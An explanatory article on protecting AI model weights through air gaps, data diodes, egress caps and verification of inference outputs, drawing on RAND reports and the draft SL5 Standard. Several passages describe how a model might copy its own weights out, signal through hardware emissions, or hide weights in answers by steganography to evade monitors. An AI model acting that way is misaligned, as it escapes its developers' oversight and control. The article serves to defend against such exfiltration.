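# Physical isolation of AI systems and control over the copying of models

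## What a model is as a file, and what isolating it means

Physical isolation of an AI system means running it on computers with no connection to outside networks, or only a closely restricted one. Armed forces, stock exchanges and operators of nuclear plants isolate some of their computers this way. With AI, the purpose is usually to protect the trained model, which is a large file. Anyone who copies that file to suitable hardware can run it. Isolation is one way to control copying. Developers can also cap the amount of data that leaves a building, tie a model to particular chips, or restrict what their own staff and programs may do with the file.

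### Weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has two parts. The architecture is a fixed plan for a long calculation, and the weights are the numbers used in it, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights. A program runs the calculation on huge amounts of text, compares each result with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to improve the next result slightly. The weights therefore store what the model learns. To use the model, a computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's words into numbers, and runs the calculation.

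Weights are expensive to produce but cost very little to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thought might be inferred from the structure of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, says the thief gets "immediate, deployable capability", which needs no further research before use.

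Copying a model's file does not reliably copy the developer's safeguards. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the file. Safety training is stored in the weights, but anyone who holds them can train it away, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. RAND has already counted one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

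Weights are easier to guard than the know-how behind them. A training trick may fit into a few sentences, which an engineer can memorise and leave with, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. RAND argues for concentrating on weights mainly because of their size and because most people who work with a model never need to read them directly.

### Copying, moving and deleting

Moving a file from one machine to another means copying it to the new machine and then deleting the original. The deletion can fail, or someone can skip it, so a copy of a model may remain at a site even after one party assures another that the model now exists only elsewhere.

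The arrival is easy to check. Each side computes a short fingerprint from its file, and if the fingerprints match, so do the files. No comparable check exists for the deletion. An inspector can confirm that the weights are not on the drives the holder produces, but other copies may exist in backups, on drives the holder has kept back, or in a copy made just before the inspection. To know how many copies exist, someone would have to have controlled every machine and drive since the file was created, and outsiders have rarely had that control.

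Even developers lose track of how many copies of their models exist. RAND says one way to steal a model is to take an extra copy with weaker protection, such as a leftover checkpoint (a snapshot of the weights from partway through training), a researcher's temporary copy, or a backup the security team doesn't know about. It also points to companies that threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data. RAND therefore asks developers to keep the weights in a few central places and monitor every copy, starting at fairly modest levels of protection.

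### How large the file is

The size of a model follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters here are the same thing as weights. The number of bits per parameter determines how precisely the file records each one. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while four bits can represent only 16. Developers usually train and store models at around 16 bits, and anyone with the file can later round the numbers to fewer bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

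A model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 0.525 terabytes at 4 bits. The smaller figure is safer for planning a defence, because 4-bit versions still perform decently and a thief may be content with one. RAND advises developers to assume 4 bits when they estimate how much data a thief would have to transfer.

Published figures support the formula. *Model weights*, a documentation page from the French developer Mistral AI, lists a minimum of 250 gigabytes of memory for a model with 123 billion parameters, compared with 246 by the formula at 16 bits. For a model with 12 billion parameters, it lists 28 gigabytes at 16 bits and 16 gigabytes at 8 bits, compared with 24 and 12 by the formula. The published figures are expected to be higher, since a running model needs some working memory in addition to the weights.

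Models with a trillion parameters are no longer unusual. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, and the accompanying examples all use eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). The model consists of many specialised sub-networks and activates only a handful at a time, so each step uses only about 52 billion parameters. This saves computation but does not shrink the file, because the next step may use different sub-networks.

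A developer can encrypt the file so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. But Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference that running a model requires full access to its weights, so they have to exist unencrypted somewhere while the model runs. Trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that hide data even from the machine's operator, are an attempt to protect the weights during that time.

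### Degrees of separation

"Isolated" can describe very different arrangements. In order of strictness:

1. A filtered connection. The machines sit on a network that reaches the internet, and a firewall or similar program decides which traffic may pass.
2. A separate network. The machines connect only to one another, except at a small number of controlled crossing points.
3. A one-way link. A data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in one direction only, takes the place of the crossing points. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre, a sensor at the other, and no fibre for the return journey.
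4. An air gap. No connection, wired or wireless, joins the machines to an outside network. Data comes and goes on removable media, the drives, discs and tapes that people carry.
5. An air gap inside a shielded and guarded room. Shielding holds back stray radio signals, and guards and double doors control which people and devices go in and out.

The first of these is entirely software. A filter works if it has no flaw that an attacker can exploit and if the staff have configured it properly. RAND's examples include the bank Capital One, where a misconfigured firewall exposed the account information of 80,000 customers to intruders in 2019.

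A network with its own cables and switches is physically separate everywhere except at the points where data crosses to or from other networks. Many organisations instead separate networks through the settings of shared equipment, so how well the separation works depends on those settings.

A data diode's hardware lets data travel in only one direction. An attacker who controls every program on both sides still cannot send data the other way, because no fibre runs in that direction. An inward diode lets staff bring in data and stops weights from leaving by that route, but an outward diode, which a developer might install to send out logs, would carry weights out too. The hardware does not check what passes through it, so malicious code can enter through an inward diode along with everything else.

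An air gap is also a physical fact while it lasts. A laptop's air gap depends on software if its wireless chip is only switched off, but not if someone has removed the chip. People undo air gaps, often without meaning to, when they plug in a device to fix an urgent fault or connect the wrong cable. Many of the American government's classified networks, whose operators take separation very seriously, run automatic tests to find out whether they can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on such networks, though it is unclear how many networks that figure covers.

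The shielded room is meant to counter covert channels, which are paths that carry information though they weren't designed to, such as the faint radio emissions of a cable. RAND found that many experts think these channels are far too slow to leak a whole model, but a key that decrypts the model is tiny and could leak this way. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, calls for this fifth degree of isolation. Shielding is physical, but guards and locked doors depend on the people who staff them, and no hardware fully removes that dependence.

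RAND similarly advises developers defending against a capable state to stop trusting software or general-purpose hardware at critical junctions and to put the essential safeguards into specialised hardware.

### Theft, and models that act on their own

Isolation can protect against two dangers. The first is that foreign intelligence services, criminals, or insiders with legitimate access may steal the model, with insiders acting either willingly or under pressure. The second is that the model may act on outside systems without permission, perhaps by copying its own weights to another machine. This second danger arises because developers now let models work as agents that write and run code, and because a model may pursue aims its developers did not intend.

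Thiergart argued in her talk that developers should treat such models as a new type of insider. The draft standard says the same, and that the defences against a misbehaving model "substantially overlap" with those against states. She is the standard's lead author, so the two sources are not independent. The draft contains no measures specific to misbehaving models, but later versions are expected to address them more directly.

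The claim of overlap is sound for the file itself. Half a terabyte has to cross the boundary whoever sends it, so an air gap, an egress limit (a cap on how much data can leave in a given time) or an alarm on large transfers hinders both a thief and a model. A rule that machines with access to the weights run only code the developer has tested and signed also hinders both. Background checks, guards and tamper-resistant chips work mainly against people.

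The overlap ends where a model can do harm without its weights leaving the developer's systems. A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a model for years would let a command to an outside server through at once, because the command may be only a few hundred bytes long. A thief also has to get in or recruit an insider, whereas a model starts inside with whatever permissions its work requires, although these need not include permission to read its own weights. Confining the model's actions does little to stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. Thiergart and colleagues therefore select from the government's construction rules for secure rooms according to the threat. A developer worried only about stolen weights and keys would need a different subset of the rules from a developer who also fears sabotage or autonomous models.

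### RAND's Security Levels

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, which are ways to gain access to a model's weights or get closer to them. The vectors fall into nine categories and include stolen passwords, software flaws, bribery, wiretaps, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins.

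The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. The score is a rough estimate of how likely it is that a single operation of that class could carry out the attack against an average technology company. Eight vectors scored 1, the minimum, for the three weakest classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest. Each class has a matching Security Level, SL1 to SL5, and a protective measure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it protects against. The table describes the attackers as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restate them and gives one measure from RAND's list for each level.

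| Level | Attackers to stop | Scale of the operation | A measure that starts at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Monitoring of weight copies across the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Staff reach weights only through interfaces that make copying hard |
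| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Limits on output rate, in hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations of its class, but says only that someone could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. It also exempted models in production use from the isolated network, because customers need to reach them online. It left the protection of those models at SL5 to further research. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

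These levels are based on expert judgement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. There is little public evidence to settle this, because most attacks by the strongest states never become public. RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. An air gap around the main copy of a model does not protect a forgotten copy on a laptop. It also does not prevent distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the old one's answers, if the public can still query the old model.

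All of this concerns closed weights, which the developer keeps to itself. Guarding a particular copy is pointless once the developer has published the model, and RAND leaves such models out. For example, news.at reported that the weights of Mistral Large 4 have been on the download platform Hugging Face since 29 October 2026, under a licence that requires a separate agreement from anyone who wants to offer the model as a service. Mistral can enforce that licence in court, but it cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

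There are five main views on what a developer should do with closed weights, and a single design can combine several of them. Advocates of a full air gap argue that a determined state will eventually get through any network connection, so the machines that store the most capable models should have no connection to the outside. Others would keep a connection but limit how much data can pass through it, so that copying a whole model takes too long to be useful. A third group would make the weights usable only on approved machines, which prove their identity and software by attestation (a signed statement from the chip). Researchers who worry chiefly about the model's own conduct want isolation to limit what it can reach and do, whether or not anyone tries to steal it. Critics of strict isolation reply that it slows research and cuts off customers, and that the added protection often does not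 justify these harms.

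## The case for cutting the network

Firewalls, login pages and encrypted tunnels depend on software, and large programs contain flaws that their makers haven't noticed. An ordinary criminal may never find a usable flaw, but a leading intelligence service pays people to look for them full time, keeps the good ones secret, and can wait years to use them. It only has to succeed once, because the theft of a model can't be undone. Advocates of a full air gap therefore expect a state to get through any network connection eventually.

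A simple formula shows why patience matters here. Suppose an attacker has a probability p of getting through one connection in any given month, and treat the months as independent. The chance of at least one success in n months is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attacker has a 2 per cent chance, p, of getting through a connection in any month, an invented figure, the chance of at least one success over three years is about 52 per cent. With ten such connections it is above 99.9 per cent. Nobody knows the true value of p, and months are not independent in practice, since defenders repair flaws and attackers learn. Better software only lowers p, which a patient attacker can make up for by waiting, while removing the connection reduces p for that route to zero.

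An attacker who cannot use the network can still bribe an employee, break in, tamper with a chip before delivery, or listen for stray signals. Most of these methods require someone near the site or in the supply chain, and the defenders may catch that person. But a state with enough money can try all of them, so an air gap without strong walls and careful purchasing would only shift the attack to these routes.

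### The SL5 Standard's attacker and date

The most detailed public design of this kind is the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, whose technical track has about 100 members from AI laboratories, government and data centre companies. The standard assumes an attacker at the top of RAND's scale, with about 1,000 people, years of time and up to $1 billion. This attacker has expertise years ahead of anything public and can use access that its state has built up over decades. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also assumes that attackers include capable states and sophisticated insiders, because AI data centres concentrate so much value in one place.

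Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a laboratory to get more of a model's value from internal research than from selling access to it. The whole design depends on this forecast, because the laboratory's own staff and programs can use a model behind an air gap, but the public cannot query it over the internet. If laboratories keep earning mostly from customers, the standard will suit their unreleased models, and the rest will need some other arrangement.

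By 2028/2029, the task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, though it doesn't ask them to work this way from now on. Preparation has to start early because a shielded building takes years to plan and construct, and chip makers have to settle security features before they finalise a design. Version 0.1 therefore contains only measures with long lead times. RAND had already argued in 2024 that adequate security would take immediate investment, well beyond what laboratories seemed likely to make.

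### From the outer network to the enclave

The outermost boundary in the design of Thiergart and colleagues surrounds the SL5 Network, where the laboratory develops, trains and internally uses its models. No part of this network connects to an outside one, but it may cover several sites, including an office in another city, joined by encrypted links. At the edge of each site, two devices from different manufacturers encrypt the traffic in turn, so that a flaw in one does not expose it. "Air gap" is a slightly loose term for this arrangement, because the cable between two sites crosses ground that the laboratory does not control, where only encryption keeps the traffic from outsiders.

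Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone. A Black Zone is an area with no such path, and one building may contain both. A terminal in a downtown office therefore needs the same kind of room as the data centre if it can reach the SL5 Network.

The construction rules for Red Zones come from ICD 705, the American directive on rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, and the openings for power, air and fire suppression must not break it. Soundproofing prevents people outside from overhearing conversations. The rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires them, and any such windows must be fixed shut and shielded against light and radio. Sensors cover the entrances and the interior. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is lying open in the room, or within 15 if it is locked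 in approved containers. Fences and controlled areas around the shell are meant to reveal intruders before they reach it.

The government accredits real intelligence rooms. Here, the company's chief security officer or site manager would accredit the building, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance. The doubt seems well founded, since the person who signs works for the company that wants to open the building.

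Shielding stops radio signals at the edge of the Red Zone, and power conditioning prevents outsiders from learning about the computation from the current the machines draw. All equipment runs on cables, and staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The racks that process the protected models get their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. This extra layer is proposed because states can extract information from emissions, and because an advanced model might vary its machine's emissions to send messages. It is still undecided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

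People enter and leave through a small vestibule with interlocking doors and sensors to detect anyone who slips in behind an authorised person. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times.

Inside all this, the Weight Enclaves hold the machines that need to read the weights directly. These machines are used for training, answering requests, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and research into a model's internal workings. Each enclave lies within a single facility, and no network cable may join two enclaves directly, so large transfers between them travel on encrypted drives. When enclave traffic leaves a Red Zone, it runs through hardened and alarmed conduit even if it is encrypted. The ordinary rules for intelligence rooms require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

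Code runs in an enclave only if the laboratory has tested, approved and cryptographically signed it, and the AI chips themselves must block unsigned code. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding there. A researcher who wants to examine something in the model must write a program and have it approved, rather than typing commands in a live session as researchers elsewhere do. The rule leaves an attacker much less software to exploit.

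The standard calls the enclaves air-gapped too, but their boundary lets approved code in and allows requests and answers to cross, while hardware caps the outgoing data. On the scale of separation set out earlier, an enclave is a separate network with controlled crossing points, and the air gap is around the SL5 Network.

### One experiment, inside and outside

Suppose a protected model is used as a researcher to study whether a new training recipe helps small models learn faster. The model has to run in the enclave, where its weights are kept, under approved software. It reads earlier results and writes a plan, perhaps with the code for the experiment, but the enclave isn't allowed to execute that code.

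Before the text crosses the boundary, software in the enclave can strip out the model's intermediate reasoning and send only what the experiment needs, which saves outgoing capacity. Thiergart and colleagues suggest going further in some cases by having the protected model send a high-level plan for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

The experiment runs in the wider SL5 Network, on a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges. This arrangement lets the code run without the full human review, because an automated laboratory might produce far more experiments than people could read. The small model that the training produces can also be kept outside the enclave, as long as it stays below the capability threshold that the laboratory has set for protected models. The results go back into the enclave, where the protected model uses them to plan the next run.

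If the experiment had involved fine-tuning the protected model itself, it would have taken longer, because the code would have had to be tested and signed before running inside the enclave.

The division keeps unreviewed code away from the weights, but it puts that code on the same network as the laboratory's research software, which the standard also treats as an asset to protect. Only the confinement of each machine and the outer air gap protect that software from a malicious experiment, so the outer gap would matter even if the enclaves were perfect.

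### What still has to cross the gap

An isolated laboratory needs fresh text, code and scientific data, and any of these can carry an attack. A document may contain instructions meant to hijack the model that reads it. Training data may contain a concealed pattern that teaches the model a hidden harmful behavior, and code may include passages written to fool an AI reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues therefore send everything from outside to a physically separate staging area first. Automatic detectors screen it there, and people examine everything the detectors hold back, or a sample of it. The laboratory records which version of the detector passed which data, so it can screen old material again when detection improves.

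According to the paper, the best available defences "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and dealing with the threat would take research breakthroughs that may not come. An air gap does limit what a successful attack can achieve, because malicious content that gets in has no connection over which to send information out or receive further instructions. The content can still sabotage research.

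They are similarly unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a state, even with several good encryption devices in series. If none can, large transfers between sites will have to be carried on physical drives, which would restrict or rule out training one model across several sites. Such training normally depends on fast connections because the sites repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights. They suggest one speculative alternative, a form of training in which the sites would exchange corrections once a day on physical media.

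The draft also gives no figure for the cap on outgoing data and leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Those choices could change the cost a great deal.

### RAND's narrower facility

A laboratory that trains models and runs experiments changes its software constantly, but a facility that only answers questions with a finished model can avoid most of those changes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a strategy for such a facility, also aiming at Security Level 5. The strategy divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes, and relies on formally verified protocols (communication rules backed by a mathematical proof) wherever data passes between parts. The software stays fixed, and few people get physical access.

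*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March 2026, shows some of the reasoning behind these choices. It describes an attempt to protect an AI data centre against a state. Steve Comer works at RAND, and the decisions on the slides resemble those in the August report so closely that they probably come from the same work. Comer and Young first listed the losses they wanted to prevent. They then drew a generic data centre as a series of process steps, removed every step and feature the mission did not need, and specified how each remaining controller should behave.

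The resulting centre tolerates delays and runs intermittently, on custom equipment with fixed software and no networking. Few physical goods go in, and hardly anyone works on site. Comer and Young think adding controls to general-purpose machines "has limited upside". The argument for the air gap applies to features as well as cables, since nobody can attack a remote update function that a machine doesn't have.

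RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design too inflexible for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a slightly surprising choice given the slides' assumption that users can wait, but it would make sense if the waits were short and predictable.

### How one-way links can carry a conversation

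Most network programs cannot work through a data diode without changes, because they need replies and a diode carries data in only one direction. Normally the receiver confirms each piece of data and the sender resends any that are lost. With a diode, the sender has to number its messages so that the receiver can detect gaps, and either send everything more than once or add extra data from which the receiver can rebuild missing pieces. If a message is still lost, the sender cannot find out through the link.

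Armed forces have long used diodes between networks with different levels of secrecy. *vCDS*, a paper by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues that the US Air Force cleared for release in 2021, describes two common alternatives. In one, an operator uses a separate computer for each network and often moves data between them on removable devices. In the other, a single computer runs a virtual machine for each network, and software keeps them apart.

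The same paper uses a classic rule for confidentiality, the Bell–LaPadula model. A program may read only information at or below its own level of secrecy and write only at or above that level, so information can move up but never down. If the outside world is low and the machines with the weights are high, an inward diode enforces this rule in hardware by letting questions in and nothing out.

A service that never answers is useless, though, so an answer has to travel in the forbidden direction. A simple layout uses two diodes:

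1. The user sends a question to an intake machine, which reduces it to a fixed format, attaches a ticket number, and sends it through the inward diode.
2. On the protected side, a checking program discards anything that does not fit the format. The model computes an answer.
3. A guard, which is a small program that inspects each outgoing message, checks the form and length of the answer and passes it to the outward diode.
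4. An output machine receives the answer and uses the ticket number to return it to the right user.

Two opposite diodes allow traffic both ways, but unlike an ordinary cable, they separate the incoming path from the outgoing one. An attacker who takes over the intake machine can send malicious questions in but gets nothing back there, while taking over the output machine lets him read the answers but not send anything in. To steal the weights from outside, he has to compromise the protected side through questions alone and then get the data past the guard. He also loses the error messages and confirmations that help attackers adjust their attempts. The attack remains possible, but it has to go through one narrow place, where the designers can concentrate their effort and limit outgoing data.

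Formal verification is useful there because it proves that a program follows its specification for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A computer usually checks the proof. The method is practical only for small programs, which is a good reason for RAND to insist on minimal, purpose-built components. Daughety and colleagues built their own design on seL4, a small operating system core with proofs of this kind. They distinguish a trusted system, which people believe will stay secure, from a trustworthy one, for which there is a proof, and claim that proven trustworthiness "cannot be broken". That claim is too strong, because a proof doesn't cover requirements that the designers left out of the specification, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as expected, which a chip altered in the factory may not do.

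They also complain that the Department of Defense runs most of the existing equipment for moving data between secrecy levels, and that outsiders cannot examine it independently. A private laboratory might find this equipment hard to buy and even harder to check.

### The NIST draft keeps the connection

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard as an overlay, a set of additions and settings for a catalogue of security measures published by NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's programme for a July workshop on AI data centre security includes a talk by Thiergart on the overlay (NIST, 2026). NIST's own draft, from the same month, takes a different approach.

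In their draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone connects to the outside world. It has a gateway that passes incoming requests to the right servers and another machine that transfers large datasets in and out. They add that some high-security centres can limit the rate of traffic at these points. They mention physical air gaps once, as something operators sometimes need to keep training data untainted and lawful, but do not propose them as a defence against the theft of weights.

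It relies mainly on zero trust, the principle that every user, device and program must continually prove its identity and permissions, even inside the network. Guo and Tomlinson write that this prevents model theft even if an attacker controls one component. That may be true for most attackers. But the checks are also software that can be attacked, and an operation of 1,000 people would try to compromise more than one component.

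The two documents conflict less than this suggests, because they deal with different kinds of facility. The NIST draft describes commercial data centres that many customers share, and it leaves buildings, staff and suppliers to a separate project. In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson share the SL5 group's worry about long-distance links. They warn that training across several data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or insert themselves between the two ends. Their example is Microsoft, which connects distant sites with dedicated fibre so that they can work on one model almost in real time. The SL5 Standard would not allow that connection between two Weight Enclaves.

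### No working example yet

Neither strict design has a track record. The SL5 Standard is a preliminary draft for facilities that may exist in two or three years. RAND says organisations can build its centres today with proven technologies, but in the same summary recommends that they begin detailed design and prototyping. Both statements can be true because diodes, shielded rooms and verified software have been in service elsewhere, but combining them around the hardware a large model needs is a separate engineering task, and failures often occur where the parts meet. No operator appears to have announced a pilot since the report came out in August.

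In her talk on data centre security, Thiergart said that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

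## The case for limiting how much data can leave

Most laboratories earn money by answering customers over the internet, so they cannot disconnect the models they sell. They can instead limit how fast data can leave. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, while a typical text answer takes up a few kilobytes. A laboratory can therefore set the limit high enough for the answers but so low that sending out the weights would take months or years.

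A limit on outgoing data works whatever method the thief uses. He may take control of a server through an undiscovered flaw, or disguise the data to get it past a filter, but neither reduces the number of bits he has to send. Only compression does that, and it can shrink the file considerably. Defenders can't foresee a state's methods, so against a state the limit has a large advantage over measures that each block one kind of attack.

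### How long a theft takes

The time follows from one division:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second

The 2.1-terabyte model from the earlier example is 16.8 trillion bits. The table gives the transfer time for that file and for its 4-bit version. The last column shows how much text the same line could carry, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, where each token takes about 17 bits without compression.

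| Outgoing rate | 2.1 terabytes (16-bit) | 0.525 terabytes (4-bit) | Text over the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 28 minutes | 7 minutes | 600 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 194 days | 49 days | 60,000 tokens a second |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5.3 years | 1.3 years | 6,000 tokens a second |

At 1 megabit a second, a laboratory could still serve about 1,200 users at once if each answer appeared at 50 tokens a second. The times in the table assume that the thief uses the whole line, but in practice he would have to leave most of it to the users, because somebody would notice if the answers stopped.

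An uncompressed token takes up about as much space as a 16-bit parameter, so all of a model's answers take up less space than its weights if it writes fewer tokens in its lifetime than it has parameters. If it writes a thousand times as many tokens as it has parameters, a connection with enough capacity for those answers could carry the weights out many times over.

### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate this ratio in an early public statement of the idea, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He started from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that the most efficient training run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. He argued that a laboratory's best model would probably process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, because with heavier use it would be worth training a better model.

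Much less data has to leave than the 2,000 tokens per parameter at the upper end of that range, so a cap may still be workable. Most of those tokens are input, which never has to leave. The model's intermediate reasoning and the drafts it rejects when it writes several answers and picks the best can also stay inside. Compression reduces the size of the output that does have to leave.

Greenblatt imagined a future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. The result depends heavily on the assumed model size and compression rate. With a model of 1 terabyte, the same books would take up ten times as much space as the weights. Fabien Roger ran a compression experiment with small open models for the post and got below 1 bit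 per token, but 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write more predictably.

In a later note, Greenblatt called the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because laboratories, particularly OpenAI, had turned to smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, which would take up only 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. He added that much of what such models generate is reasoning that users don't need to see, so less data has to leave. Models with a trillion parameters have since become common, which somewhat weakens the concern about smaller models.

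Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave about a 25 per cent chance that a cap on outgoing data could cheaply force any thief to break in physically. He gave about 60 per cent to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees.

### Where the cap sits

Greenblatt divides the service between an inner data centre, which holds the weights, and an outer one, which deals with users. The outer centre sends questions to the inner centre, which returns compressed answers. The cap applies to the line that carries the answers. Incoming data needs no cap, so some of it could arrive over one-way cables. Researchers who use the model heavily would work in a third centre next door, which would have its own restrictions on outgoing data.

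He would count the outgoing data several times. Optical splitters would copy the signal to separate counters, some of them made by unusual manufacturing processes in case an attacker had tampered with the normal ones. The counters would have no internet connection, only a display for staff to read. He would also make the cable physically unable to carry data at more than a low rate, in case all the counters fail.

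The SL5 Standard caps outgoing data at the boundary of each Weight Enclave, so answers to the laboratory's own researchers also count against the cap. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, because a state that has reached the weights may also control the computer running a software limit. A transmitter built to send at most 1 megabit a second cannot exceed that rate, whatever commands it receives. The draft standard also calls for traffic analysis and monitoring for hidden messages, but relies on the cap if a thief evades both.

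The laboratory would set the cap on the rate of outgoing data based on the size of the model and how long theft must remain infeasible. If the model will be obsolete in three years, delaying theft by three years is enough. To stay under the cap, the laboratory can keep programs that use a lot of model output inside the enclave and send out only combined results. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that cross the boundary. A laboratory where this is false needs other controls.

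### What Anthropic introduced

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of the stricter protections it adopted for its model Claude Opus 4. These controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic from the environments where the weights are stored, though the announcement does not specify the rate. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected.

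This is a weaker guarantee than the one Thiergart and colleagues want. Anthropic's limit gives defenders time to detect a theft, so it helps only if they do detect it, whereas a low enough hardware cap would work with nobody watching. The weaker guarantee fits Anthropic's stated aim of protecting against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic also reported that limiting the traffic improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its staff first had to find out what data was leaving and why.

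Anthropic employees have continued to work on the idea. Four are listed as contributors to the SL5 Standard, and some helped write two papers on tightening the cap.

### Checking answers by recomputing them

A thief who controls the server can hide the weights in ordinary answers by influencing the choice of words, a technique known as steganography. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) proposed an early countermeasure that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. A careful thief can evade this filter by choosing only among plausible words.

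In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter test by checking whether the model would have picked exactly this token. This is possible because the model's choices are not truly random. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token, then uses a number derived from a starting value, the seed, to pick one. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore give the same answer. Rounding can differ between runs, however, so about 2 per cent of tokens in the experiments could have come out differently.

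The scheme has six steps:

1. A server between the model and the users logs every question, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code.
2. A separate verification server, with its own trusted copy of the model, draws a random sample from the log. The thief must have no way to predict which answers it will draw.
3. The verification server runs each question and its logged answer through the model in a single pass. This gives the probabilities at every position at once, so checking an answer costs much less than writing it.
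4. Using the logged seed, the server estimates how likely an honest run was to pick each token, with an allowance for rounding differences.
5. If an honest run could plausibly have picked the token, the server classes it as safe. If not, the token is suspicious when it was among the model's top candidates (the top eight in the main results) and dangerous otherwise.
6. The operator combines the scores by user, machine or period and responds, for instance by slowing down an account, isolating a server, or generating an answer again before it goes out.

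The thief can hide information in a token only when he has a choice of which token to send. If two tokens are acceptable, he can hide 1 bit, compared with about 16 bits if he could use the whole vocabulary. Adding up these amounts across all the tokens gives an upper limit on what he can hide, whatever code he uses.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, a thief could send out data undetected at less than 0.5 per cent of the text's full capacity, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

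The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in the abstract but as 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. At 1 per cent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five false alarms. At 0.01 per cent, about one such answer in twenty would contain any. In either case the operator has to pool the alarms, and the paper does not specify how, because the method depends on how the thief spreads his data.

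The sample can be small. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. This protection fails if the thief can alter the log, choose the seeds or take over the verification server. That server also holds a copy of the weights, but it only needs to send out verdicts, so its egress limit can be extremely low. Rinberg and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by having a small one propose tokens. Some versions of it accept more than one possible token, which would give a thief more room to hide data.

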